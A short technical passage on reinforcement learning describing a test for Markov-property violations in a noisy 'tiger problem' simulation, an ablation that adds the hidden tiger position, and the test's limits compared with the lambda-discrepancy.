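Shi and colleagues also tested a version of the tiger problem in which the agent listens 20 times and each sound is correct 70% of the time. At the 10% significance level, the test detected a violation of the Markov property in well over half of the simulated datasets under almost all conditions. When they added the tiger's true position to the observations, the rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen level. This is a privileged-information ablation without a trained agent, since adding one hidden variable made the observations Markov.

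With little data, the test may miss a real violation. It may also find one that doesn't matter for the task. If an unrelated video plays behind a robot, several past frames may predict the next frame better than one does, even though the robot needs only its current position and velocity. The video wouldn't change the λ-discrepancy, because it doesn't affect the robot's return.
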